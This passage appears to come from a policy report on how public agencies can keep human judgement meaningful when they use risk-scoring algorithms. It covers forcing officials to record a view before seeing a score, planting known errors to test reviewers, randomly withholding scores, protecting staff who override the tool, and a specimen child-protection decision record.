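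Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency publishes a written case for using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on open and rigorous tests for the task. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

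Those laboratory experiments would start with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then move on to officials. The agency would adopt the system only if officials proved able to oversee it, and would then keep monitoring those officials. No policy in Green's survey required such a test. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

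### Whether the standard would keep out useful tools

Officials without an algorithm also make mistakes, and nobody asks them to prove by experiment that their decisions are good. A county that waits for proof before using an algorithm may therefore be keeping a worse method. In the Colorado trial, children had about three fewer injury admissions per 100 when teams could see the score. If that estimate is right, a similar county that handles 3,000 children a year and waits two years for evidence would have about 180 more injury admissions than if its teams had seen the score.

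Green's laboratory tests might also have missed this benefit. The Colorado teams seem to have gained because they reexamined the details of each family after seeing the score, and an online volunteer with a short summary has few details to reexamine. Grimon and Mills doubt that results from online experiments carry over to complex social policy.

But the figure of 180 is known only in hindsight. Another county might have bought something like Michigan's fraud system, and a modest test would have stopped it. Green adds that an agency can reject an algorithm and still improve its decisions in other ways. A sensible compromise is to let a randomised trial on real cases count as the required experiment, as long as the agency can switch the tool off afterwards. Officials would then use the tool for half of the families during the wait, and the other half would provide a measure of how well officials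 decide without it. Green's wording is stricter, since he wants laboratory evidence before officials use a system in practice.

### Showing a probability without a recommendation

The simplest measure is to remove the word "Investigate" and show only how often children with similar records went into care. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when the legislature added advice to a risk level they could already see, so removing advice should give officials back some of the choice. The Colorado tool gave no recommendation, and Grimon and Mills estimate that teams did better with it than they would have under a mandatory threshold. But the trial compared the tool with no tool, so it cannot show whether leaving out the advice helped.

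Showing officials a probability also doesn't help if they don't read it. The Colorado screen showed one in the bottom corner, ranging from under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 to 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20, but the teams talked only about the score. An agency could show "14 in 100" instead of the score, but that design seems to be untested in child protection.

Decisions would probably be less consistent, because teams may disagree about whether 14 percent is high. An agency like Allegheny County's would also lose the default that seems to have made staff look again at the most worrying reports.

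### Recording a view before the score appears

In this practice, the official enters "visit", "close" or "not enough information" before the software reveals the score. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step at the moment of decision that makes people think a problem through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time.

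Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
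| Right, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |

Designs that forced people to think made them better at catching bad advice, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The designs did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, participants were right about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67 percent of the time with a forcing design. The forcing designs probably also led people to reject some good advice. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile in a public office depends on whether accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice does more harm.

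The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording a view over a 30-second wait. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that chooses its screens by asking staff which they prefer may end up with ones that work less well in those cases. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly.

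Results from work closer to an official's are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates still moved towards the AI's. The study measured this as

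(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

and the average was 0.51. An expert who first estimated that 20 percent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI estimate of 40 percent, would typically end up near 30. Time pressure strengthened the pull. Moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But an official who has formed a view will not necessarily stick to it. A written first view at least lets a reviewer see how far the official moved.

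Teams may also enter "not enough information" less often than they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two experiments in which people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the time. People who could consult an AI almost always answered, though they were free to decline. A team that knows a score is coming may therefore be reluctant to admit that it doesn't know enough.

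Some experts recommend that officials make their own decision before seeing the algorithm's output, but they have not tested this measure. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, suggests it for tasks that are not urgent. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) proposes a similar procedure for forensic mental health assessments, called sequential unmasking, in which evaluators study the core evidence before they see anything that might sway them.

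The main drawback of these practices is the time they take. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes one way to limit this, which is to give people longer when the model is unsure. In its experiment, this reduced their tendency to stick to the AI's answer when the model was both unsure and wrong. Another risk is that a county could pay for a score that hardly anybody uses. Douglas County's teams reached a view before seeing the score, which then changed only two decisions in the transcripts.

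### Reasons for agreeing

Many agencies ask officials to give reasons for overriding an algorithm's recommendation but not for following one, which makes following it the easier choice. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that difference and show whether the official had any reason beyond the recommendation.

This measure seems to be untested in public offices. Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices that still need evaluation, but does not mention reasons for agreeing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work as showing that people rely less on AI if they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But that earlier work appears to be the experiment with the meals, where none of the three forcing designs asked people to do this.

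If an office makes 1,000 decisions a week and agrees with the software in 900 of them, spending two minutes writing reasons for each agreement takes 30 hours, most of a full-time job. Staff may also paste in the same sentence every time, or let a language model write it. An agency could limit the work by requiring reasons only for decisions that harm someone, such as stopping a benefit. It could also require one fact from the file that supports the decision and that the model did not use, which is harder to reuse from case to case.

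### Telling staff what the model did not see

A short notice beside the score could state what the score leaves out, such as "This score does not use today's allegation." Officials would then know where to look for information that might change the decision. Workers in the Colorado trial knew what the model used, although the screen did not explain why a particular score was high. Before the trial, trainers had shown them cases where following the score would be wrong. One was a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no history, which would score low even though the law required the county to investigate. Grimon and Mills think that knowing the inputs helped workers use the predictions well, but they did not test this separately.

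A notice about what the model left out may work better than an explanation of the score. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Comparing a call note with a notice that the model has not used it takes very little effort, while checking a list of weights takes much more.

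The notice must be specific, because staff will soon stop reading a long list of general warnings. Managers may also fear, as Allegheny County's did, that staff who know the model's inputs will adjust their entries to get the score they want. Telling staff only what the model leaves out helps them do this less than telling them the inputs would. EDPS also recommends showing staff examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Green accepts that training can reduce the bias but says it can't eliminate it.

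### Withholding scores at random

An agency can find out what effect a score has by hiding it in some cases, as happened by accident with the morning and afternoon fault. Hiding the score doesn't protect the person in the case, but without this test the agency can hardly tell whether its other safeguards work. In their child protection trial, Grimon and Mills assigned cases by mother because households often change. When the trial ended, the county made the score available for everyone.

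A smaller version could run permanently. Suppose a county receives 10,000 reports a year and hides the score in 500 of them, chosen at random. If teams investigate about 30 percent of reports, the county could estimate the score's effect on that rate to within about 4 percentage points. That precision would be enough to detect a change like the one in Dane County's bail hearings, but the sample would be far too small to show whether children were safer, since even the Colorado trial, with 4,681 children, left some doubt about injuries.

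Some families would miss out on a score that might have helped them. That seems acceptable while nobody knows whether the score helps, but it becomes harder to defend as the evidence improves.

Agencies can test newer tools in the same way. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. But that trial, like the one in Colorado, tested whether a tool helps officials. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested one of the forcing designs with working officials on real cases.

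### Planting known errors

*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. These answers don't show whether the checkers would notice a mistake. Airports test this in their X-ray screeners with software that adds a fake weapon to an image at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends similar tests for people who oversee algorithms, partly because attention fades when real errors are rare.

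A benefits agency could test its officials by adding invented claims with wrong recommendations to their queue. It would also need to add invented claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect result. The agency must remove the invented claims before anyone pays them, and must never give a real claimant a wrong recommendation as a test.

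EDPS gives no results for this method in public offices. A small number of tests could also mislead managers. An official who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could be from about 40 to 80 percent. The results are therefore more useful for judging the office's procedures than for ranking its staff. Staff who expect punishment for missing a planted error may also reject good recommendations to be safe.

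Managers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Some faults also don't show in a single file, such as the discrimination in the European Commission's experiment with hiring and banking professionals. Even the fair system in that experiment reduced gender bias without eliminating it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). To find such a fault, an agency would have to compare many decisions, for example on pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality.

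### Protecting staff who depart from advice

Officials won't use the other measures if they expect trouble for disagreeing with the algorithm. EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It adds that staff in the Commission's experiment tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, whether or not the employer had stated those interests openly.

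An agency could promise not to discipline officials who give reasons for departing from an algorithm's recommendation, even if the decision turns out badly. Managers would judge those reasons by what the file contained at the time, and would have to stop using override counts in appraisals. After a serious error, EDPS recommends investigating the whole system before blaming the person who used the algorithm. Green would likewise hold officials less accountable when nobody could reasonably expect them to check the algorithm.

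Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the UK regulator's view that reviewers must be confident they will not suffer for overriding a system. The regulator also wanted reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output. Checking for evidence of assessment matters because a manager who looked only at agreement would push staff to override good advice.

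No source here tests whether such a promise changes what officials do. It could also protect bad decisions, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The promise should therefore cover individual departures but let the agency look for patterns, such as an official who departs from lenient advice mainly for one ethnic group.

### A specimen decision record

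A record can combine several of these measures. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on the UK's test of meaningful involvement, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part in each decision and says that occasional spot checks are not enough. The guidance doesn't prescribe a form. The one below is an invented example for the case of the seven-year-old whose teacher called the hotline, and it assumes that one of the two earlier reports concerned the previous tenants.

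| Field | Who completes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Hotline worker | Teacher says the boy has come to school hungry for two weeks and puts himself to bed |
| View before the score | Team | Visit. We don't know whether an adult is home at night |
| Inference | Software | Two earlier reports on this household |
| Check of the inference | Team | Opened both files. One concerns the previous tenants. The other concerns this mother, and the investigator found no neglect |
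| Prediction | Software | Score 17. About 25 in 100 children with this score enter foster care within two years |
| Use of the prediction | Supervisor | None, because the score counts a report about another family. Asked the records office for a correction |
| Not in the model | Software, then team | Today's allegation. The boy's grandmother moved in on Saturday |
| Recommendation | Software | "Investigate", which appears for every score above 15. The hotline director set this threshold |
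| Final decision | Supervisor | Send an investigator today |
| Reasons | Supervisor | A young child has gone hungry for two weeks and may be alone at night, so we suspect that he is in danger now |
| Best reason against | Supervisor | His grandmother may be feeding him, but he was still hungry on Monday |
| Agrees with the recommendation? | Supervisor | Yes, but did not rely on it |

A form that said only "Investigate: accepted" would have hidden the wrong match, and the next team to discuss this family might have trusted the same score. If the mother asks why someone came, the supervisor can give her the reasons without mentioning the 17. An auditor can compare the team's first view with the final decision and see who chose the threshold.

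Software can fill in its own fields on the form, but the team has to write the rest, which might take four of the five to ten minutes it has per case. Tired staff may start copying the previous day's reasons. The form is untested, so a county would do well to try it first with a few randomly chosen teams and see what they write.
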